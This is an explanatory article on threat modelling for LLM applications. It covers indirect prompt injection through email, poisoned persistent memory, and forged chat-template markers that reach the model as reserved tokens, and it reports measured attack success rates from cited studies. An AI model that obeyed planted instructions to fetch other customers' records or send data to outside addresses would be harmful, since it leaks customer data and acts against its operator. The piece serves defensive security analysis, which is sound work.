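# Using technical documentation of AI systems for security threat modelling

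## Threat modelling and how an LLM application handles a request

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system to work out how someone could misuse or break it, and deciding what to do about each problem. Engineers prefer to do it early, before most of the system is built, when the design is still easy to change. The result is a threat model, a structured account of what the system protects, what can go wrong, and what its builders do about it.

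Threat modelling is harder for applications built on large language models (LLMs), which generate text by continuing the text they receive, because the builders usually did not make the model. They rent it from a supplier or download it, and much of what they know about its behaviour comes from the supplier's manuals, test reports and configuration files. Their threat model therefore depends partly on other people's descriptions, and it can fail where those descriptions are incomplete, out of date or easy to misread.

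### The four questions and the basic vocabulary

Threat modelling usually works through four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about each problem and, finally, "Did we do a good job?" In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) explains why he worded them so plainly. Asking what a team is working on, rather than what it is building, keeps attention on what is still easy to change. Asking what can go wrong brings in people who would otherwise get stuck arguing over what counts as a threat. The third question allows for responses other than a fix, such as dropping a risky feature, shifting the risk to another party or knowingly accepting it.

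The fourth question has two versions. The one in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, is "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack grants that this wording suits organisations that are just starting, but he thinks it draws attention away from the long term because "good enough" is hard to assess.

An asset is something of value that the system has to protect. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* counts credit card data as an asset, along with less tangible things such as customer trust. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body's security group, defines a threat as a circumstance, event or action that could do harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to cause that harm.

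To answer the first question, teams often draw a data flow diagram, which shows the system as external parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. They mark trust boundaries on the diagram where data passes between parties with different privileges. Microsoft advises that data crossing a trust boundary may need to be checked or blocked. Teams can then check the diagram against a list such as STRIDE, which covers six classes of threat, though Microsoft cautions that a checklist can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch.

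### Who writes the documentation, and for whom

For a threat model, technical documentation means published material that describes how an AI system behaves. It comes in several forms with different authors and readers.

| Document | Author | Intended reader | What an analyst can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API references and guides (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests through which one program uses another) | The model's supplier | Developers who build applications on the model | What goes into a request, and which party runs each operation |
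| System cards | The model's developer | Customers, researchers, regulators | Capabilities, safety tests and known weaknesses |
| Protocol specifications, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting models to external tools and data | The maintainers of the protocol | Programmers who implement either end of the connection | What each side has to check, and what it may leave to the other |
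| Published configuration files, such as tokenizer files | The publisher of the model | People who run the model on their own machines | How messages become the numbers that the model processes |

Few people read technical documentation to look for attacks. Developers open an API guide to get something working, and the guide is written for that purpose, so it may mention a fact that matters for security only in passing, in a sentence about convenience.

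W3C asks specification writers to list the threats their specification addresses, the threats it leaves to implementers, and the external threats outside its scope. It singles out dependency threats, which come from technology that a system relies on but does not control. A rented language model is one such dependency.

Guidance for builders tends to start with the system documentation they have written themselves. Amazon Web Services' *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* applies the four questions to LLM applications and tells teams to begin with their own documentation of data flows, design decisions and assumptions about how the model will interact with other components. This is sensible, but builders can only document what they know about the model, and they have to get that information from the supplier's documentation.

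### One request, step by step

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its customer service staff. The assistant reads customer email, looks up customer records, sends email and keeps notes in persistent memory (information stored in one session and read in later ones). The assets to protect include the records, the notes and the company's ability to send email under its own name. On a data flow diagram, customers and staff are external parties, the application is a process, and the records and notes are data stores. If the company rents its model, the supplier's service is another external party. An important trust boundary runs around the inbox, because anyone can write to it but only staff are supposed to give the assistant instructions.

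A member of staff now asks the assistant to answer the latest email about a late delivery.

The application first assembles a list of messages, each with a role. A system message holds the developer's standing rules, and a user message holds the request. The application also sends descriptions of the available tools. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the Claude API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and the developer's own system prompt. The description of the email tool therefore reaches the model as text in the same prompt as the company's rules.

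Next, the chat template joins all this into one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for people who run models themselves, says that "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". A token is a unit of text, identified by a number, that the model reads and writes. The roles appear only as markers in the sequence. In the guide's example, two models built from the same base model use different markers for the same roles, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Training determines how a model interprets each marker. Many templates use reserved tokens as markers. These have their own numbers, and an ordinary message should not be able to produce them.

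The sequence has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account in one request. According to Anthropic's pricing notes, tokens are used not only by the conversation but also by the names, descriptions and schemas of the tools, every tool call and every tool result. A very long customer email takes up space in the same window as the developer's rules. When a conversation outgrows the window, one remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a shorter representation.

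So far the model has no email to answer. It cannot open the inbox, so it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies the arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out what follows when the function belongs to the application:

1. The model's response arrives with a field showing that it stopped in order to use a tool.
2. The application runs the function, here by fetching the email.
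3. The application sends a new request with the original messages, the model's response and a further message that contains the result.
4. The cycle repeats until the model stops for some other reason, such as having finished its answer.

The message in the third step contains the stranger's email and has the role of user, the same role as the staff member's request, although a block inside it identifies the email as a tool result. The email also stays in the sequence, so it is part of the model's input when the model produces the calls to request the customer's record and then to send a reply.

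At the end, the model may ask to save a note, for instance that this customer prefers to be contacted by telephone. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model again only makes the request, and the application writes the file to storage that the company controls. The application can load the file into a later conversation. The email that prompted the note may no longer accompany it by then, and a note with no recorded source doesn't show whether its content came from staff or from a stranger.

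### Instructions and data in one channel

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man distinguishes this from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the chat. An indirect attacker does not need access to the chat, and could reach the example assistant with only the company's email address. A customer's email might contain a complaint along with a request to look up somebody else's record and send it to an outside address. If the model complies, the application will have fetched an email, looked up a record and sent a message, with every component working as designed.

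A similar problem occurs in databases. Many applications build a database command by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language programs use to communicate with databases. If the input itself contains SQL, the database may execute it. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, recommends the parameterised query, in which the developer defines the command first and passes in the values separately. If a visitor then types SQL into the name field, the database searches for a customer with that exact text as a name instead of executing it.

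A database treats commands and values differently. The prompt of an LLM has no equivalent separation, and David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks it may never have one. He wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 because many colleagues with experience in web security assumed that the two problems were alike. On his account, an LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far, so training it to favour instructions over data adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

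That is accurate as a description of behaviour, but a little too strong as a description of the input. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that reserved tokens record where each message begins, and that a very small network could identify the sender by looking back to the latest one. However, nothing compels the model to use these tokens. During training, cues such as writing style or the look of the surrounding text identify the sender almost as well, and the models the researchers examined relied on mixtures of such cues.

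The researchers then tested the consequences by giving six models malicious office tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for prompt injection. Each task came either as a request from the user or inside a tool result that imitated a user's message. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6 per cent of the tasks when the user asked and 29.7 per cent when the request was in the tool result. For Claude Opus 4.8 the figures were 34.8 and 22.0 per cent, the widest relative gap among the six. Comparing the results with those for the user's own requests separates mistaking the sender from willingness to do harm. The setup favoured the attacker, however, because it allowed any text in the tool result, with no filtering, and a real mail system may be stricter.

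David C proposes treating the LLM as a "confused deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The analyst should ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, the programmer and writer, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the example, an assistant that has just read a customer's email could still reply to that customer about their own order, but could not open other records or write to new addresses. The application's code has to enforce this, because the attacker may have misled the model.

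### How a sentence in a manual becomes an assumption

The company might put such a check in its own code, in front of the email function. Someone on the team has read in Anthropic's guide to tool use that "The model never runs anything on its own," so the team concludes that every action the assistant takes passes through the company's code, where the check will be applied to it. That conclusion is a documented assumption, meaning a statement that is taken from documentation and that the safety of an application depends on.

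The team's assumption holds for sending email, because the company wrote that function and nothing goes out until the company's code runs it. But according to the next sentence of the guide, the code may also run on Anthropic's servers, and a later passage lists the tools concerned: web search, web fetching, code execution and a search over tools. For these, Anthropic usually runs the operation and feeds the output back to the model before the application receives a response, so the response usually shows the operation only after it has run. If a colleague later switches on web fetching so that the assistant can look up delivery notices, the team's assumption becomes false, even though the sentence in the manual is still true.

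A careful entry in the threat model would include the sentence, its source, the date someone read it, the tools it covers, the control that depends on it, and what would make that control fail. AWS suggests stating the resulting threat in a fixed order of source, preconditions, action, impact and assets. Here the statement might read: "A stranger who can email the company, while web fetching is on, can cause web requests that the company's check does not inspect in advance, which may disclose customer details and damage the confidentiality of the records." Whether such a request could carry customer details out depends on the limits the supplier places on the fetching tool, so the team would need to look for those limits in the documentation.

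The team could simply leave the supplier's web tools off in any session that reads outside mail, or write its own fetching function so that the check applies. AWS recommends at least one control to prevent each threat and one to detect it. The team could detect this threat by logging the tool use shown in each response.

The assumption is also specific to one provider. Zep's *Memory security best practices*, from a company that sells memory storage for AI applications, warns developers not to assume that a field called "system" or "tool" has the same security properties across providers. A team that switches to another provider's model has to check the assumption against that provider's documentation.

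### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A supplier's documentation is good evidence of what the supplier disclosed or promised on a given date, but weaker evidence of what the software does. Finding that out takes experiments. A controlled experiment can show that a particular feature, such as the position of a text in the context window, changes how specific models behave under stated conditions. Its percentages, like those for the unfiltered tool results above, apply to those models and that setup, and do not give the odds of an attack on a particular company.

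Vulnerability reports describe flaws in real products. For example, the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-34451 Detail* records that certain versions of Anthropic's software kit for TypeScript checked the location of memory files too loosely, so a model manipulated by prompt injection could read and write outside the memory directory. Such a report establishes that the flaw existed in those versions. It does not show how common such flaws are, because researchers examine some products more closely than others and suppliers do not publish everything.

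A description of a method for deriving threats shows where the method directs an analyst's attention, but not whether it helps. To learn that, researchers have to watch people use the method and count the threats they find and miss, and the results apply only to the participants and systems studied. Tests of tools that generate threat models automatically have a further problem, because the scores depend on a reference list of threats. If the experts who wrote the list missed a threat, a tool that correctly identifies it may lose marks.

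## What the documentation states and what it omits

A supplier's manual can describe a rule that software enforces and a behaviour that the model learned in training side by side, in similar wording. An analyst using the manual for threat modelling has to examine each statement separately, then look for threats that no statement covers.

### Recording a documented assumption

The entry for each documented assumption should give the source, the date of reading, the default, who enforces it, what fails if it is false, how to test it and which product version it describes.

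The default is what happens when the builder changes nothing, and it may have exceptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks the user to confirm trust the first time it runs in a codebase or connects to a new MCP server. Anthropic adds in a note that this check is off in non-interactive runs, except in one mode. A team that writes down "new servers need confirmation" and later moves the program into an unattended nightly job may lose the check without realising it has changed a security setting.

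The provider's software or the application's own code can enforce a restriction, or the restriction can depend only on how the model tends to behave. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the file system in Anthropic's hosted agent service rejects writes to a memory store attached as read-only, so this protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to deliver outside content only in tool results, because training has made Claude sceptical of instructions that appear there. That tendency may well reduce the number of successful attacks, but it isn't enough for a control that must never fail. Words like "usually" and "is trained to" are a good sign that the documentation is describing a tendency.

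The team should be able to run the test on its own installation. To test the read-only store, someone can ask the agent to write to it and then check that the contents haven't changed.

Versions and dates matter because the pages change. In June 2026 Anthropic's guide to its hosted memory stores gave a limit of 2,000 memories per store, while a later copy gives 10,000. The date printed on a page can also be misleading. *Memory & context management with Claude Sonnet 4.6* (Notov, 2025), a tutorial on Anthropic's site, is dated May 2025 but describes a memory tool whose version name contains an August 2025 date. The team should therefore record the day it reads each page and keep a copy. Zep advises developers to pin their API and model versions and to reread the provider's documentation at each upgrade.

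Zep also suggests what to look for when a team adopts an unfamiliar provider: which channel's instructions have the highest authority, how the API links a tool result to the request that prompted it, whether the API can enforce a fixed format for tool arguments and outputs, and whether the application can restrict tools and require approval before they run.

The record should also note what the documentation omits. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers publish about AI agents, uses "None found" where the survey found no public information and "None" where it could confirm that a feature was absent. The distinction is just as useful in a threat model, because a team can design around a confirmed lack of rate limits but needs to ask the supplier if it has only found no mention of them.

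### The memory tool page, read for security

The example assistant keeps its notes with a tool of the kind described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*. The tool gives the model a directory of files and six commands for viewing, creating, editing, inserting into, deleting and renaming them. The discussion below is based on the September 2026 copy of the documentation, which describes tool version `memory_20250818`.

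When a developer switches the tool on, the API adds an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to view the memory directory before doing anything else, record its progress as it works, and assume that its context could be lost at any moment. A reviewer who reads only the developer's own prompt will miss this instruction. Anthropic's software reliably adds it, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow it. If the model follows it, a planted note can influence later tasks unrelated to the email it came from. The instruction also encourages the model to write notes in the same sessions in which it reads strangers' email.

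The application executes every file operation, just as it sends the email, so the company's code can refuse, alter or log any request. But the company has to implement these controls itself, including the separation between users. The directory name the model sees is only a prefix, which the application maps onto real storage, perhaps a folder for each user. If the example company maps it onto one folder for the whole customer service team, a note that the model writes in one colleague's session because of a stranger's email can be read in every other colleague's sessions.

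Some of the sample code is deliberately incomplete. The Go, PHP and Ruby examples keep their notes in the program's working memory, and Anthropic mentions in one sentence that these demonstration stores skip the path validation needed in a production handler, the part of the application that carries out the model's requests. The omission does little harm in the demonstration because there are no files on disk to expose, but it becomes dangerous when a developer swaps in real file storage and keeps the rest of the sample.

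The page also documents that the `create` command in the reference design returns an error if the file already exists, while the model's description of the command says it "creates or overwrites" a file. Anthropic accepts either behaviour. The mismatch may come from older wording, since in November 2025 Anthropic still described the command to developers as "Create or overwrite a file", and Notov used the same words in a copy from April 2026. A handler that overwrites lets a misled model replace a legitimate note, and the old text is lost unless the application keeps versions. Returning an error doesn't fully prevent this, because the model can still delete the file first or edit it with another command.

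These statements, and two others from the page, could go into the company's threat model as follows.

| Statement and default | Who enforces it | What can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model views memory first (whenever the tool is on) | The API adds the instruction; the model follows it by habit | A planted note influences unrelated tasks | Store a harmless marked note, start an unrelated task and see in the log whether the model reads it |
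| The application executes every file operation (always) | The application's code | Another program writes to the same storage and bypasses the checks | Compare the handler's log with the changes in the storage |
| Paths stay inside the memory directory (no check in the demonstration stores) | The handler | The model reads or changes other files | Give the handler paths outside the directory and confirm that it rejects them all |
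| `create` does not overwrite (reference behaviour) | The handler | A false note silently replaces a true one | Create the same file twice |
| The model cannot delete the whole memory directory (the model is told so) | The handler, which has to reject the request | One request erases every note | Ask the handler to delete the directory |
| Claude usually refuses to store sensitive information | The model's habit | Customer details end up in the notes | Send emails with invented card numbers and search the notes |

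Anthropic's list of security considerations has four items: sensitive information, file size, expiry and path traversal, which means using a crafted path to get out of the permitted directory. For expiry, Anthropic advises deleting files that have not been accessed for a long time. This keeps storage tidy but is a poor defence against a planted note, because the rule never applies to a note that the model opens in task after task.

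Both copies of the documentation make the application responsible for preventing path traversal. The November 2025 copy states, "Your implementation MUST validate all paths to prevent directory traversal attacks." The September 2026 copy puts this requirement in the setup steps, where the handler "must reject paths outside /memories" and developers are directed to read the section on path traversal before writing one. Both copies list the same five safeguards. The first, checking that a path starts with the name of the memory directory, isn't enough by itself. According to OSV's *Memory Tool Path Validation Allows Sandbox Escape to Sibling Directories* (2026), this check let through neighbouring directories with similar names in the flawed versions of Anthropic's TypeScript kit. The second safeguard, working out where the path really leads, is therefore the one to insist on.

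### A warning on other pages

None of the four items covers instructions that an attacker plants in memory. Yet the page's example shows the model opening a file of customer service guidelines and using them to answer a ticket, so the tool is meant to let stored text influence the model's later work.

Anthropic does give the warning elsewhere, in its guide to memory in the hosted agent service. Stores attach with read and write access by default, and Anthropic warns that if the agent handles untrusted input, a successful injection could write malicious content that later sessions read as trusted memory. It recommends read-only access for any store the agent doesn't need to change. But the guide is for a different product, and a developer who builds a handler for the memory tool has little reason to read it.

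Notov's tutorial does cover the same tool, and it calls memory poisoning a critical risk, but only near the end. It suggests filtering content before storing it, keeping memory separate for each user or project, logging and scanning every operation, and telling Claude to ignore instructions found in memory. The last suggestion again relies on habit, and it is awkward for an assistant that keeps its working guidelines in memory.

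Anthropic's main page on prompt injection covers emails, web pages, documents and tool results but doesn't mention memory. The model receives memory files as tool results, so the page's advice on tool results ought to apply. That advice also tells developers not to put their own instructions in tool results, because the model may ignore them or flag them as an attack. The memory tool page, however, shows the model following a company's guidelines after reading them from a tool result. Neither page explains how the model should distinguish a company guideline from a stranger's instruction when both come from the same directory. The threat model should record this as an open question.

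Zep, by contrast, states the danger at the top of its security page, along with a rule that memory may serve as evidence for a decision but never as permission to act. It recommends storing the source and review status of each item, and setting those labels in application code instead of taking them from the model. In the example, the note about the customer who prefers the telephone would carry the label "customer email, not reviewed". If the note also contained a new email address, the company's code would send records only to the address in the customer database. If a session reads outside mail and doesn't need to remember anything, the handler can reject writes to memory.

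Documentation for a vendor's other products, or for a competitor's, is worth reading too, because it may describe a threat that applies just as well to the product being analysed.

### What disclosure studies find missing

An analyst can find Anthropic's warning by searching, but for many products there is much less to find. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public documents, websites, demonstrations and papers. A second person reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to send corrections. They received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

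The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about 17 per cent. In the eight safety fields, 135 of 240 entries were empty, or 56 per cent. The share of empty safety entries was 66 per cent for business platforms, 60 per cent for browser agents and 44 per cent for chat applications. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

Only four of the 30 agents had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The others at best had a card for the underlying model. This is a serious gap for threat modelling, because a model's card doesn't cover what happens once somebody adds tools, memory and permissions. Only nine agents had documented sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), and nine had no documented guardrails. The builders of business platforms often leave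 guardrails to the customer. HubSpot reports that an outside firm penetration-tested its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

The survey's researchers didn't test any of the agents, and a field may be empty because the company has a good safeguard but hasn't disclosed it. Even so, an outside analyst can't rely on a safeguard they don't know about.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators, covering the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

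The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. The researchers changed many of the indicators that year, added companies, and had to gather the information themselves for six that did not submit a report. The 2024 rise also came partly from a change of method, which let companies publish new information in the reports they submitted. Some information really was withdrawn, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, which is another reason to keep copies.

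The score is only a rough guide for security work because much of it concerns training data, computing power and economic impact. A company could score well in these areas without telling customers how its model treats a tool result. Individual indicators can be more useful than the total. For example, Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except its bug bounty for AI flaws (payments to people who report them) and its policy on keeping and deleting data, both of which a threat modeller would want to know about. Companies tend to publish test results for capabilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

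### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a minimum for part of this documentation. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare two sets of documents. Annex XI lists what authorities can request, and Annex XII lists what providers must make available to businesses that build the model into their own AI systems. The company with the example assistant would probably count as such a business if it put the assistant into service in the EU under its own name.

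Several items in Annex XII help an analyst draw the data flow diagram for a threat model and find the trust boundaries. The provider must describe how the model interacts with outside hardware or software, which versions of related software apply, and what technical means a builder needs for integration, such as instructions for use and tools. It must also give the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as the length of the context window.

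Annex XII doesn't expressly require known weaknesses, the results of prompt injection tests or the rules by which a model ranks conflicting instructions. Annex XI includes a description of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack the model, but this goes to the authorities and applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training compute exceeds a certain amount. A builder could still argue for more information under Article 53, which says the documentation must give builders a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", because a tendency to obey instructions in a stranger's email is surely a limitation. However, the same article protects trade secrets and exempts many free and open-source models from the documentation requirements of both annexes.

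The code of practice the European Commission published in July 2025 sets out some of the procedure. It is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply. They fill in a standard form that marks which items are for builders, keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release, and publish a contact point. If a builder needs more information to understand the model, the signatory normally has to supply it within 14 days. This right to ask may be more useful to a security team than the form, because the team can put the open question about guidelines in memory directly to the provider.

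Signatories to the code scored slightly higher in the transparency index than other companies, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to information on matters such as usage policies. The signatories' higher scores therefore aren't evidence that the code has improved security documentation.

### Whether detailed documentation helps attackers

The obvious objection is that attackers can read the documentation too. The memory tool page, for example, states that the model checks its notes at the start of a task, which is useful to someone who wants to plant a note. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) makes a broader version of this argument. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because they can patch it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same of AI research, where some weaknesses have no ready fix. Prompt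 injection fits that description fairly well.

The usual reply goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything but the key. A design that relies on secrecy will fail once somebody understands it. An attacker can also learn much of what is in an API guide by renting the same model and watching what it does. Defenders could experiment too, but each company would have to repeat the work, and those that skipped it would build on wrong assumptions. The lack of a patch arguably strengthens the case for telling builders about a flaw, because they can't repair the model but can still take away its permissions.

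That reply works well for stable facts about the design, such as who runs a tool or what the API adds to a prompt. It is weaker for the wording of attacks that currently succeed or the exact rules of a filter, which an attacker may be able to tune against. Unfixed flaws are a separate case. Anthropic asks people who find one in Claude Code to report it privately and allow time for a fix before going public. Similarly, under the European code of practice, developers of systemic-risk models may have to publish summaries of their safety reports, but they can remove details that would undermine their protections. Suppliers can therefore publish how often injections succeed, and under what conditions, without including the strings that worked.

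### Promises and behaviour

Even with complete documentation, an analyst would have only the developer's claims about how the system behaves. Anthropic writes that Claude automatically checks its memory directory and usually refuses to store sensitive information, but the page gives no rate for either, and an attacker will look for the exceptions. The two indexes don't supply these rates because they measure what companies publish, so a company can score well by frankly describing a vulnerable product. The tests in the table would give the example company some answers, but only for its own installation on the day it ran them.

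## Experiments on tokenisation

A tokenizer turns text into token numbers, some of which are reserved to mark where messages begin. Whether untrusted text can produce these reserved tokens depends on the tokenizer. Researchers can test this closely on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because they control exactly which token numbers reach the model.

### From characters to numbers

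Most tokenizers divide text into subwords, which are often shorter than a word. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the tokenizer's builders start with single characters and repeatedly join the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. This gives an ordered list of merges, which the tokenizer applies to any text it receives.

Take the word "resend" and an invented list of four merges:

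1. The tokenizer splits the word into r, e, s, e, n, d.
2. The first merge joins e and n, which gives r, e, s, en, d.
3. The second joins r and e, which gives re, s, en, d.
4. The third joins s and en, which gives re, sen, d.
5. The fourth joins sen and d, which leaves re and send.
6. No merge joins these two, so the tokenizer looks up their numbers, say 310 and 4821, and passes them to the model.

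The model receives token numbers rather than letters. It uses each number to look up a vector, a long list of values learned in training, and calculates with these vectors. If somebody types "resned" instead of "resend", the tokenizer can merge only r and e, so the model receives five tokens instead of two. In practice, many tokenizers start from bytes, the 256 basic values in which computers store text, so they can encode any text.

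### One marker, two encodings

The model's publisher adds reserved tokens to the vocabulary separately from the tokens produced by merges, and lists them in the tokenizer's configuration. Before applying any merges, the tokenizer scans the text for the exact characters of each reserved token and replaces every match with that token's number.

The chat template writes its markers as text and relies on a scan to convert them to reserved tokens. The scan matches characters regardless of who wrote them. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the marker that opens a message is twelve characters long. If those characters appear in a customer's email and the email is scanned, they become the same reserved token that the template produces. Without the scan, they become six ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to identical text, so a reader can't tell from a text-only log which one the model received.

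Whoever runs the tokenizer decides whether it splits special tokens that appear in the input text. The supplier decides this for a rented model and the company for a downloaded one, often through a setting that nobody has looked at. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the reference page for a widely used software library, documents an option called `split_special_tokens`, which is off by default. In the page's example, a marker for the beginning of a sentence becomes one token with the option off and three with it on.

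The default matters in practice. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for serving models. They put the characters of six markers in user messages and tool results, and the model received every one as a reserved token. If the example company ran its assistant this way, a stranger's email could contain text that the model receives as the genuine end of the tool result and start of a new message.

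Forged markers make injection much more effective. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared plain injected instructions with the same instructions inside an imitation of the model's own template. On AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across six open-weight models rose from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls an attacker's tool after reading a poisoned tool result, it rose from 15.13 to 45.90 per cent. The increase varied widely between models, and on InjecAgent it was only 1.2 percentage points for Grok-2, whose template has weak markers.

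### Measuring what the reserved token adds

A forged marker changes both the text and the tokens, so these figures can't show which of the two misleads the model. Zhan and colleagues separated them by preparing each InjecAgent case in several versions:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
- **Split:** the text is identical, but the markers reach the model as ordinary tokens.
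- **Matched:** the text is identical and the markers are reserved tokens, but the tokenizer cuts some ordinary words at the start of the tool result into smaller pieces, so that the total number of tokens equals that of the split version.
- **Plain:** the same instruction has role labels in ordinary words and no markers.

The matched version is there because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and a longer, oddly divided sequence might change the model's behaviour by itself. The researchers therefore defined the gap as

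gap = attack success rate (matched) − attack success rate (split).

The experiments used 400 cases in which the injected instruction calls a harmful tool ("direct harm") and 400 in which it sends out the user's data ("data stealing"). Every comparison was run three to five times, and a gap was accepted only if it was statistically significant in every run.

| Model | Attack | Matched (%) | Split (%) | Plain (%) | Gap (points) |
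|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
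| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |

Splitting the markers lowered attack success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families, without changing any characters. The extra tokens made almost no difference, as the matched and reserved versions never differed by more than 1.7 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, a forged template with split markers did worse than plain words.

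Qwen3-8B is the exception. Zhan and colleagues found a gap of about 8 points for direct harm and no reliable gap for data stealing. Attack success on this model depends mostly on the text of the markers, and capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered it by 39 points. The model also seems to identify the forged message by reasoning about it. Qwen3-8B normally writes out reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched this off, success with split markers fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent while success with reserved tokens rose slightly, widening the gap to 50 points.

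A company that switches off reasoning to save time or money would therefore also change how much protection it gets from splitting the markers, though few people would think of reasoning as a security setting.

The researchers also tested what gives a reserved token its effect. They kept the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the vector at each marker. On Llama-3.1, the average vector of the ordinary tokens that spell out the marker gave a success rate of 58.4 per cent, against 98.2 per cent for the original. The vector of a different reserved token gave 96.1 per cent, and the vector of the nearest ordinary token gave 98.4 per cent. The effect therefore depends on the vector at that position, and some ordinary tokens have vectors close enough to produce it. This is probably because reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries during the later stages of training, so the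 model learns to treat them as reliable. In all three pairs of models compared, the instruction-trained version favoured reserved markers more than the base version did.

The large gaps on Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B were almost the same when a second program ran the models, and they changed by about 5 points at most with new samples of cases. The small gap on Qwen3-8B was less stable. It was significant in every run for only one of three samples, although a run on all 510 direct-harm cases confirmed it at 7.1 points. It also varied from nothing to about 19 points across three versions of the forged text.

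The gap was smaller on complete tasks. In AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if the attacker's goal is reached after the tools have run, it was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on the larger Qwen3-32B. Many of these attacks fail even without the splitting, so it has fewer to prevent.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, had already tried a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent. They concluded that the attack relies on text that looks like tags, not on particular reserved tokens.

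Zhan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the measurement. Deng and colleagues used only cases where the forged template had succeeded and a plain injection had failed, and in those cases the probability started at its maximum. At that level, how strongly the model favours the call can change considerably while the probability barely moves. When Zhan and colleagues measured the probability on their own cases, the character-by-character split lowered it by only 0.14 points on Qwen3-8B, but by 40 points on Llama-3.1. When they let Qwen3-8B generate its full response and counted successful attacks, the same split lowered the success rate by 54 points.

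The choice of cases doesn't explain the null result, because selecting cases in the same way raised the Qwen3-8B gap for direct harm from 8.1 to 12.8 points.

The repeat may not be exact, because Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of the token that opens a tool call, while Zhan and colleagues supplied that opening themselves and measured which tool's name came next. Even so, the explanation is convincing, since the counts of successful attacks come from the same model and the same way of splitting. When Deng and colleagues removed the brackets from the markers, the probability fell to 0.05 per cent, which fits Zhan and colleagues' later finding that Qwen3-8B is highly sensitive to how a marker looks. Deng and colleagues' conclusion was reasonable for the model they tested, but it doesn't apply to Llama-3.1.

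### What the tokenizer option leaves out

Turning on `split_special_tokens` works as described for the markers in the main experiment, but the option applies only to tokens that the configuration flags as special. Many publishers add the tokens that surround tool calls and tool results without this flag, so the option leaves those tokens whole.

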